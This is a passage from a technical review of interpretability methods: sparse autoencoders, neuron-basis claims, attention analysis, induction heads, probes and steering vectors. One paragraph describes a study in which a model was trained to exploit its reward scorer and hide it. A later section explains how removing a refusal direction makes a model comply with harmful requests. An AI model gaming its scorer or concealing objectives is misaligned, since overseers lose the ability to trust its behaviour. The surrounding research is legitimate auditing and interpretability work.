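They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, where the SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, so the 9% figure can't be applied directly to real models. The comparison on real activations is stronger evidence. A partly random dictionary can be useful because training can still fit the rest around it, but the small gaps in score mean that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions.

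### Comparisons with simpler methods

One response is to measure whether the features help with a task, setting aside whether they are real. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores more than 200 SAEs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, on eight measures, including absorption, probing, removing unwanted knowledge and separating related concepts. Improvements in the standard scores, sparsity and reconstruction, did not reliably bring improvements on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the standard scores but substantially better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

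SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with other methods on two tasks in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, detecting a concept in text and steering the model to write about it. It scores detection by AUROC, the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't. A simple baseline, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This baseline scored 0.942 on average, compared with 0.695 for SAE entries chosen by their labels.

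For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. A low rating on any of these made the overall score low. SAEs averaged 0.165, difference in means 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt 0.894. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE entries made detection much better but did not improve steering.

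Part of the steering failure came from picking the wrong entries. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that the entries that respond to a concept in the input are rarely the ones that make the model produce that concept. Selecting entries by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. AxBench is therefore stronger evidence against using labels to choose among an SAE's directions than against the directions themselves.

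*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs as inputs to probes. If SAE entries match the concepts a model uses, a probe that reads a few of them should need less data than one that reads raw activations. The paper compared SAE probes with standard classifiers, such as logistic regression, on 113 classification datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes beat the baselines on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods did not consistently improve results in any of the four conditions. The SAEs did help expose mislabelled examples and misleading patterns in the data, but simple baselines could expose the same problems.

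Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar outcome in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). The team tested how well probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts from sources absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new sources. A probe on one SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new sources. Training SAEs on chat data closed about half of this gap. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

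These comparisons only cover cases where the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Training a probe is the obvious method in those cases. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The clearest positive results come from this kind of search. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as which headline gets more clicks. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, picked the entries that best predicted the outcome, had a language model describe each one, and tested the descriptions on other texts. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as recent methods based on language models alone, using a tenth to a hundredth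 of the compute.

This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for exploring data, but not evidence about the model's computation, because a hypothesis about headlines can be right even if the model never uses the entry that suggested it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to AI safety. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. SAEs were among the successful teams' tools, but those teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't isolate what the SAEs contributed.

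### Are ordinary neurons good enough?

This makes it more important to know whether a learned dictionary improves on the model's own neurons. In the MIB benchmark, SAE features were no better than individual neurons at locating causal variables. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits without first training a dictionary. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons that work together. In one case, six such neurons and four that are always on could replace the whole MLP computation of six layers with little change to the prediction. Many other prompts had no such explanation.

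The start-up Goodfire has made the strongest case for neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence that led it to SAEs. Some of that evidence came from his own work with Olah on InceptionV1. For instance, the neuron that responded to both cats and cars turns out to detect a V shape that the two share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were interpretable rose from almost none to 99–100%.

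His alternative to superposition is that a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call these patterns unrelated.

Cammarata's main figure for language models concerns neuron poles. In most current models, an MLP neuron can take positive or negative values, and it adds its value times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. A value of −5 therefore pushes in the opposite direction from +5, and each sign counts as a separate pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He says these numbers depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as "one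 thing". That is a large concession, because the two sides mostly disagree about whether cases like "diy" and "iy" are one thing.

The companion paper tests the claim more directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. They reported three main results:

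- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- When they traced what drives each neuron and what reads its output, most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.
- AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.

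The descriptions also passed harder tests. Where a neuron was strongly active, simulating its activity from the description alone repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is impressive because it requires predicting how neurons respond to new inputs. The 95% figure is weaker evidence because random text is an easy contrast. If a neuron responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would test its description better than a recipe would.

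Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons do within circuits. The results on random dictionaries make this comparison essential. A neuron's direction is special only because the nonlinear function acts on it separately. If arbitrary combinations of neurons had equally few roles and equally good descriptions, the method would find order in any direction, and the results would give no reason to prefer neurons.

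### What critics make of it

Reactions to the essay were mixed. Newsroom America reported that Potts considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

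The most specific reply concerns sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token. Larger models need a smaller share, but the number still goes up:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
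| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number of neurons in that share grows about 20-fold. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one token, so a 92% cut can still leave a mechanism too large to inspect. Each neuron may still be readable, as Goodfire claims, and a single behaviour may depend on only a handful of them.

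inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Goodfire left intact. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the experts' apparent cleanness came from how the model sorts tokens among them. A neuron that receives only legal text will look like a legal neuron. inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether this applies to Goodfire's model, or whether the 90% figure holds up.

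testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different worry, about the texts. The reply proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. These tests seem worth running, because safety researchers care most about unusual behaviour, and an average loss over ordinary text could hide a large failure on rare inputs.

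*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) independently supports part of Goodfire's case. It looks at what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work looked at what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on another about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The prompts are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

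Some neurons still seem to respond to a mix of unrelated text. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, shows one neuron in a Gemma 3 model that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The second had an automated interpretability score of 0.93, so a high score doesn't rule out such a mix. The paper displays only three neurons, and the model has just 270 million parameters, so this is weak evidence of how common mixed neurons are in large models.

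SAEs may still be useful even if nearly all neurons are clean. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition in MLP neurons would cause too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons they could interpret instead. Goodfire's results are therefore more directly relevant to transcoders, which replace MLPs, than to these SAEs.

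*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks, the kind of test SAEs had struggled with. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Using neurons doesn't require training a dictionary, and their directions don't depend on an SAE's random seed.

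## What can attention patterns show?

Dictionaries and neurons mostly describe what a model represents at one token position. Attention heads move information between positions. They seem easier to inspect because each attention weight is a number for a pair of tokens, so researchers can display the weights as a heatmap over the prompt without training anything. But the heatmap doesn't show what information the head moved or whether that information affected the output.

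### Where a head looks and what it moves

Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The scores, weights and output at position i are then as follows, where j and m run over the positions up to i:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ

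Here d is the number of entries in a key, and W_O is a fourth learned matrix. Researchers call W_Q and W_K the head's QK circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. They call W_V and W_O its OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves from those positions. A heatmap shows only the weights aᵢⱼ.

Suppose a head gives a comma an attention weight of 0.8 and "Mary" a weight of 0.2. After multiplication by W_O, the value vectors are (0.1, 0) for the comma and (0, 3) for "Mary", so the comma contributes (0.08, 0) to the head's output and "Mary" contributes (0, 0.6). On a heatmap of the weights, the comma looks four times as important, but the vector from "Mary" is 7.5 times as long. Even that vector may have no effect if nothing later in the model responds to its direction.

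The highlighted word can also be misleading, because the residual stream at a position holds more than the word itself. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, while replacing it with other African countries gave a median of 0.27. The head seems to respond to a mismatch between countries, which the heatmap alone does not show.

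### The 2019 dispute

Many text classifiers of the late 2010s used a recurrent network to give each word a state that also depended on the words around it. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states, and a final layer made the prediction. Papers often presented the attention weights as an explanation of the prediction, for example by highlighting "waste" in a negative film review.

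Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient of the prediction. On the classification tasks, the average rank correlation with the gradient was between 0.08 and 0.47 for a recurrent network, and between 0.65 and 0.81 for a simpler model that processed each word separately. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent network, because each of its attention weights applies to a state that mixes many words rather than to a single word.

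They then kept the states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same, and often found them. In the film review, they could move the emphasis from "waste" to "was" without changing the verdict.

Changing the attention weights can leave the output almost unchanged when the states at different words would push it to similar values. For example, if the states at three words would push the output to 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, any set of weights gives a result between 1.9 and 2.1. The weights did matter when a few words were decisive, as in the hospital notes of patients with diabetes.

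Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the test had separated the weights from the model that computes them. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text independently, so there might be no single model that would produce them all. The search was also easy, because an average film review has 179 weights to adjust and only one number to preserve. They proposed four tests with tighter controls:

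- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by less than 0.01. A model that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything.
- They retrained the model with eight random seeds to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights were stable on short sentences about films but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so large changes there are less surprising.
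- They trained one adversarial model to match the original's predictions on all texts while attending elsewhere. On film reviews, it kept an F1 score of 0.906 with clearly different weights, though the differences were less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's search.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversarial model's weights.

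The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that the same prediction can often occur with very different heatmaps, and this held for the adversarial model under fairer conditions. A heatmap alone therefore can't identify the words responsible for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention weights still contain information about which words are useful. But a word can be useful to a second classifier without having caused the first one's prediction, so their test doesn't establish faithfulness.

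A reasonable-looking heatmap is also weak evidence. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models to produce misleading attention maps that people found believable. The specific results from this period don't carry over to transformers, which have many heads in many layers, but studies of transformers need the same controls.

### Building a stronger claim: induction heads

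Identifying an induction head requires measuring its output as well as its attention pattern. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting "Sally" after "Aunt Sally … Aunt". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's score. Random tokens are a good control because the model can't have memorised the sequence.

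In small models without MLPs, the weights show how this works. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before it. The induction head's keys are computed from this record, so its query at the second "Aunt" matches the key at "Sally". The OV circuit then raises the score of whatever token the head attends to. Olsson and colleagues recognised this copying by the OV circuit from the mostly positive eigenvalues of its matrix. Roughly, positive eigenvalues mean that a token's vector raises that same token's score.

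GPT-2 seems to have a second way to do this. An earlier head finds the position of the first "Aunt", and the induction head attends to the next position. Both mechanisms give the same heatmap, so the pattern alone can't distinguish them.

For the ablations, the team measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In small attention-only models, almost all of it came from the induction heads. These heads also mattered in small models with MLPs, but their contribution is harder to measure there because attention heads and MLPs could produce some in-context learning together. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

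The evidence from training covers all sizes. In-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models can't build the two-step mechanism, and they never showed this jump. To go beyond a coincidence in timing, Olsson and colleagues let each head blend every key with the one before it:

new keyⱼ = w kⱼ + (1 − w) kⱼ₋₁

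Each head learns its own w between 0 and 1. With this change, an induction head no longer depends on an earlier layer. In-context learning appeared in one-layer models too, and it appeared earlier in training in deeper models.

This is good evidence that induction heads are enough to produce the jump. In large models, other mechanisms might form at the same time, for example because the model has just learned to combine heads across layers. The team also had only about 15 saved copies of each large model from which to judge the timing. Their own grades for the strongest evidence reflect this:

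| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) clamped one head in a small model to an induction head's attention pattern throughout training. The loss then fell exponentially, without the usual delay and sudden drop. As the researchers weakened the forced pattern, the delay returned. So in that model, the time the pattern takes to form helps cause the delay.

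*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had some other way to learn the sequences. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds made little difference. These results support the claim that induction heads play a large causal role on this one task, but not that they account for most in-context learning in today's largest models.

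### Why does a head attend there?

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain the attention patterns that the original version held fixed. An attention score multiplies the residual stream at one position by the residual stream at another. If a sparse autoencoder splits each stream into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

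score = Σₐ Σᵦ fₐ gᵦ (dₐᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dᵦ) + bias and error terms

Here fₐ and gᵦ are the strengths of the features on the query and key sides, and dₐ and dᵦ are their directions. If two features have strengths 2 and 3 and the interaction between their directions is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued an "Aunt Sally … Aunt" prompt, part of the attention score for "Sally" came from features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing those features from the keys of the relevant heads, leaving the values unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. This test is much more specific than ablating the heads, because it changes only which tokens they attend to. The researchers had to edit 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention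 patterns of the other heads, editing fewer than half as many was enough.

They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they did not match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries reduced the first group's attention to "banana", increased the second group's, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

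The method explains attention scores, but each attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. A score of 5 gives a weight near 1 if the only other score is 0, and a weight of 0.5 if the other score is also 5. The dictionary's error terms also carry over into the explanation.

Other methods look for a few important directions in each head. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) searches for low-dimensional signals that the model writes at a token and that later cause a head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds readable subspaces of the queries and keys in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, then calculates how much each adds to the attention score.

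To test their account of the country head on new inputs, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as "all cities in" one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The vectors also fit this account, since a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (an average cosine of −0.47) but not from those of other cities (0.01). However, much of what the head did on ordinary text didn't clearly fit this account. The 98% figure also doesn't measure how the head's attention affects the model's answer.

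### Splitting attention into simpler parts

A single head may be the wrong unit to explain. Luger and colleagues found a head that links the two pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776", links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. A head can do several such tasks without superposition because it can write each result in a different direction, whereas a neuron has only one output direction.

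One job can also be spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trained a sparse replacement for attention layers and found that about 25% of its learned units were spread across multiple heads. Luger and colleagues, however, know of no confirmed case of a job being spread this way in a real language model. The 25% figure doesn't contradict them, because a learned unit may reflect how the replacement works rather than how the model does.

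In this replacement, each unit can write in only one direction. A head that copies any word has to write in many directions, so the method splits it into many units even if the head does a single job. Luger and colleagues suggest starting with a head whose jobs are known, splitting it into one head per job, and checking that the new heads together reproduce the original output.

Researchers can also change the model to use fewer attention connections. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this by training existing models further while keeping the original pretraining loss. The circuits that explained most of the model's behaviour on a task became orders of magnitude smaller, but the paper warns against treating these circuits as complete explanations.

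### From a heatmap to a supported claim

Suppose a head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", and a researcher wants to claim that this is why the model writes "Sally". The attention weight should at least exceed 1/m, the weight each of m tokens would get if attention were spread equally. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) uses this minimum. A weight of 0.05 exceeds it when there are a thousand tokens but not when there are ten.

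The researcher should then state a rule for when the head attends and test it on new prompts, including some where it should not attend. The vector that the head moves should raise the score of "Sally", directly or through later components. Changing the attention weights while keeping the values fixed should make "Sally" less likely, and the same change to random heads in the same layers should have a much smaller effect. To explain why the head attended to "Sally", the researcher also needs to edit the features that feed into its queries or keys.

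Lee and colleagues are much more critical of attention. They rate four families of methods, and attention is the only one they mark as failing on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability alike. They argue this in a short passage about heatmaps, which they say often help people build intuitions without giving them a testable claim. They report no experiment on attention and don't discuss induction heads.

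The verdict is fair for heatmaps shown on their own, but too harsh for the research above. Claims about attention can be falsifiable. For example, the head with three jobs appeared from its patterns to link the halves of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Some claims about attention patterns are more reproducible than others. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every multi-layer model they studied, and other researchers have since found them in newer models. But some of the 2019 heatmaps changed with the random seed, and a head often behaves differently on one task than on ordinary text. Explanations built from sparse autoencoder features are also unstable, because the features themselves are.

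For predictability, Lee and colleagues want explanations that anticipate a model's failures. Induction heads imply one such failure, because a model that has them should expect a repeated word to have the same continuation as before, even when the text continues differently. Olsson and colleagues saw this in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter". They noticed this afterwards rather than predicting it, but the same rule could be used to write new texts that should mislead the model.

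## What do probes and steering vectors establish?

Predicting a model's mistakes tests an account of a whole mechanism. Probing is a simpler test of whether an activation contains a particular piece of information. Researchers go further with steering, where they change the activation and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. They run the model on labelled text, save the activation h at each word, and look for a vector w and a number b that make

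p(noun) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

close to 1 for nouns and close to 0 for verbs. If w is (2, −1), b is −1 and h is (2, 1), then w · h + b is 2 and the probe gives "noun" a probability of 88%. Only w and b change during training, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then score the probe on text it has not seen.

High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation vector h, but not that the model uses it. If later layers depend only on the first coordinate of h and the probe reads the second, the probe can be perfectly accurate even though the information has no effect on the output.

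### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

Even the claim that the information is present needs a control, because a powerful probe with enough data can learn a task from little more than the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "love" might always be tag 12. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task:

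| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is barely more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech, but much better at memorising. Dropout, then the usual way to limit a probe's capacity, didn't improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

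When selectivity is low, a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the activations contain the information, though the information may still be there. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to the control itself. It points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best model for the task is one that only memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how few bits are needed to encode the labels given the activations. This measure accounts for the effort of extracting the information as well as the final accuracy, and removes the need to tune the probe's size.

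The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

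### Removing what the probe found

To test whether a model uses the information, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier for a property and deleted the direction it used. For a direction w of length one, this means

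h′ = h − (w · h) w

They then trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process until no classifier did better than guessing the commonest label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
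|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last row clearly shows information that is present but apparently unused. The probe identifies phrase starts more accurately than the 59% achieved by always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information doesn't hurt word prediction. The result applies only to the final layer, and BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back after the removal and retrained its output layer. For broad parts of speech, this restored accuracy to 97.3%, which suggests that the missing labels had caused the drop, rather than some other damage.

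*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and found a problem with the method. For two of the properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. INLP had deleted so many directions (765 for detailed parts of speech) that little of the activation was left in either case.

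They then tried mean projection, which deletes one direction per label, running from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. Removing detailed parts of speech this way lowered word prediction accuracy to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. With LEACE, which provably removes all linearly readable information about a property, the corresponding figures were 71.0% and 94.0%. These results still support the original conclusion, but the effect is far smaller than the INLP results suggested, with a drop of 23 to 29 percentage points instead of about 80.

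### Complete edits and selective edits

An intervention can fail by leaving some of the target information behind or by damaging something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both failures in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should agree with "boy". An ideal edit would change the subject from singular to plural in the activation and leave the number of "keys" alone. Separate probes, trained on other sentences, checked each part. Completeness measures how fully the subject's number changed, and selectivity how little the other noun's number did. (This is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

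reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

In the final layer, INLP had a selectivity of 0.78 but a completeness of only 0.33. FGSM, which follows the gradient of an MLP probe, was more complete (0.89) but less selective (0.40). The best method was AlterRep, which uses INLP's classifiers to push the activation to the plural side instead of erasing number. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity 0.72, for a reliability of 0.83. No method did well at every layer. Gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

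INLP's low completeness may be partly an artefact. INLP erases a noun's number, but no English noun lacks number, so the checking probes were not trained on activations like those INLP produces. The conflict between the two goals may also be less severe for newer methods. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a method with perfect completeness and higher reliability than its rivals on most tests, including some on Llama 3 8B.

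If behaviour stays the same after an incomplete edit, the model may be using the information that the edit left behind. If behaviour changes after an unselective edit, the cause may be damage to other information.

### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector usually comes from pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions. Each question x appears once with the answer y₊ that shows a trait and once with the answer y₋ that doesn't. If a(x, y) is the activation at the answer token in a chosen layer, the vector is

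v = average over all questions of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

Steering adds λv to the activation while the model runs, where λ sets the strength. Suppose two questions give the differences (2, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is v = (3, 0), so with λ = 0.5 an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2.5, 1). The second coordinates cancel because they are equal and opposite. Any difference that is consistent across pairs stays in v, whether or not it is part of the trait. For example, if the y₊ answer were always option A, v would partly encode the letter A.

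Successful steering shows that moving the activation along v by the amount tested is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on v. Suppose activations along v range from 0 to 2 on ordinary text, and a later neuron that triggers apologies switches on only above 5. Adding 6 always pushes the activation above 5, so the model apologises every time, even though this neuron never switches on for ordinary text.

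Also, more than one vector can usually steer the same behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, so success with one of them doesn't show that it is the model's own representation.

### The case of refusal

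Earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. A researcher can look for such a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. If adding it makes the model refuse to give a cake recipe, the direction can cause refusals. Removing it from the activations on harmful requests is a better test of whether the model normally uses it, because this takes away a signal the model produced itself. If the model then complies, its refusals depended on something along that direction.

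The direction could still represent harm, or words common in harmful requests, rather than refusal. To distinguish these, the researcher needs examples such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses (perhaps a question about how to kill a process on a computer). A refusal direction should be active on the second group and not the first. The researcher should also remove random directions for comparison, and check that the model still does well on unrelated tasks. The result may hold only for chats, so the researcher should repeat the tests on other kinds of text.

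### How reliably do vectors steer?

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured the logit difference between the two answers at seven steering strengths and fitted a line to logit difference against strength. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model in the direction opposite to the intended one. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the questions. An average can hide the problem, because a vector with a slope of 2 on half the questions and −1 on the rest still has a mean slope of 0.5.

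Part of the variation came from the format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though each option was the target equally often in the training data.

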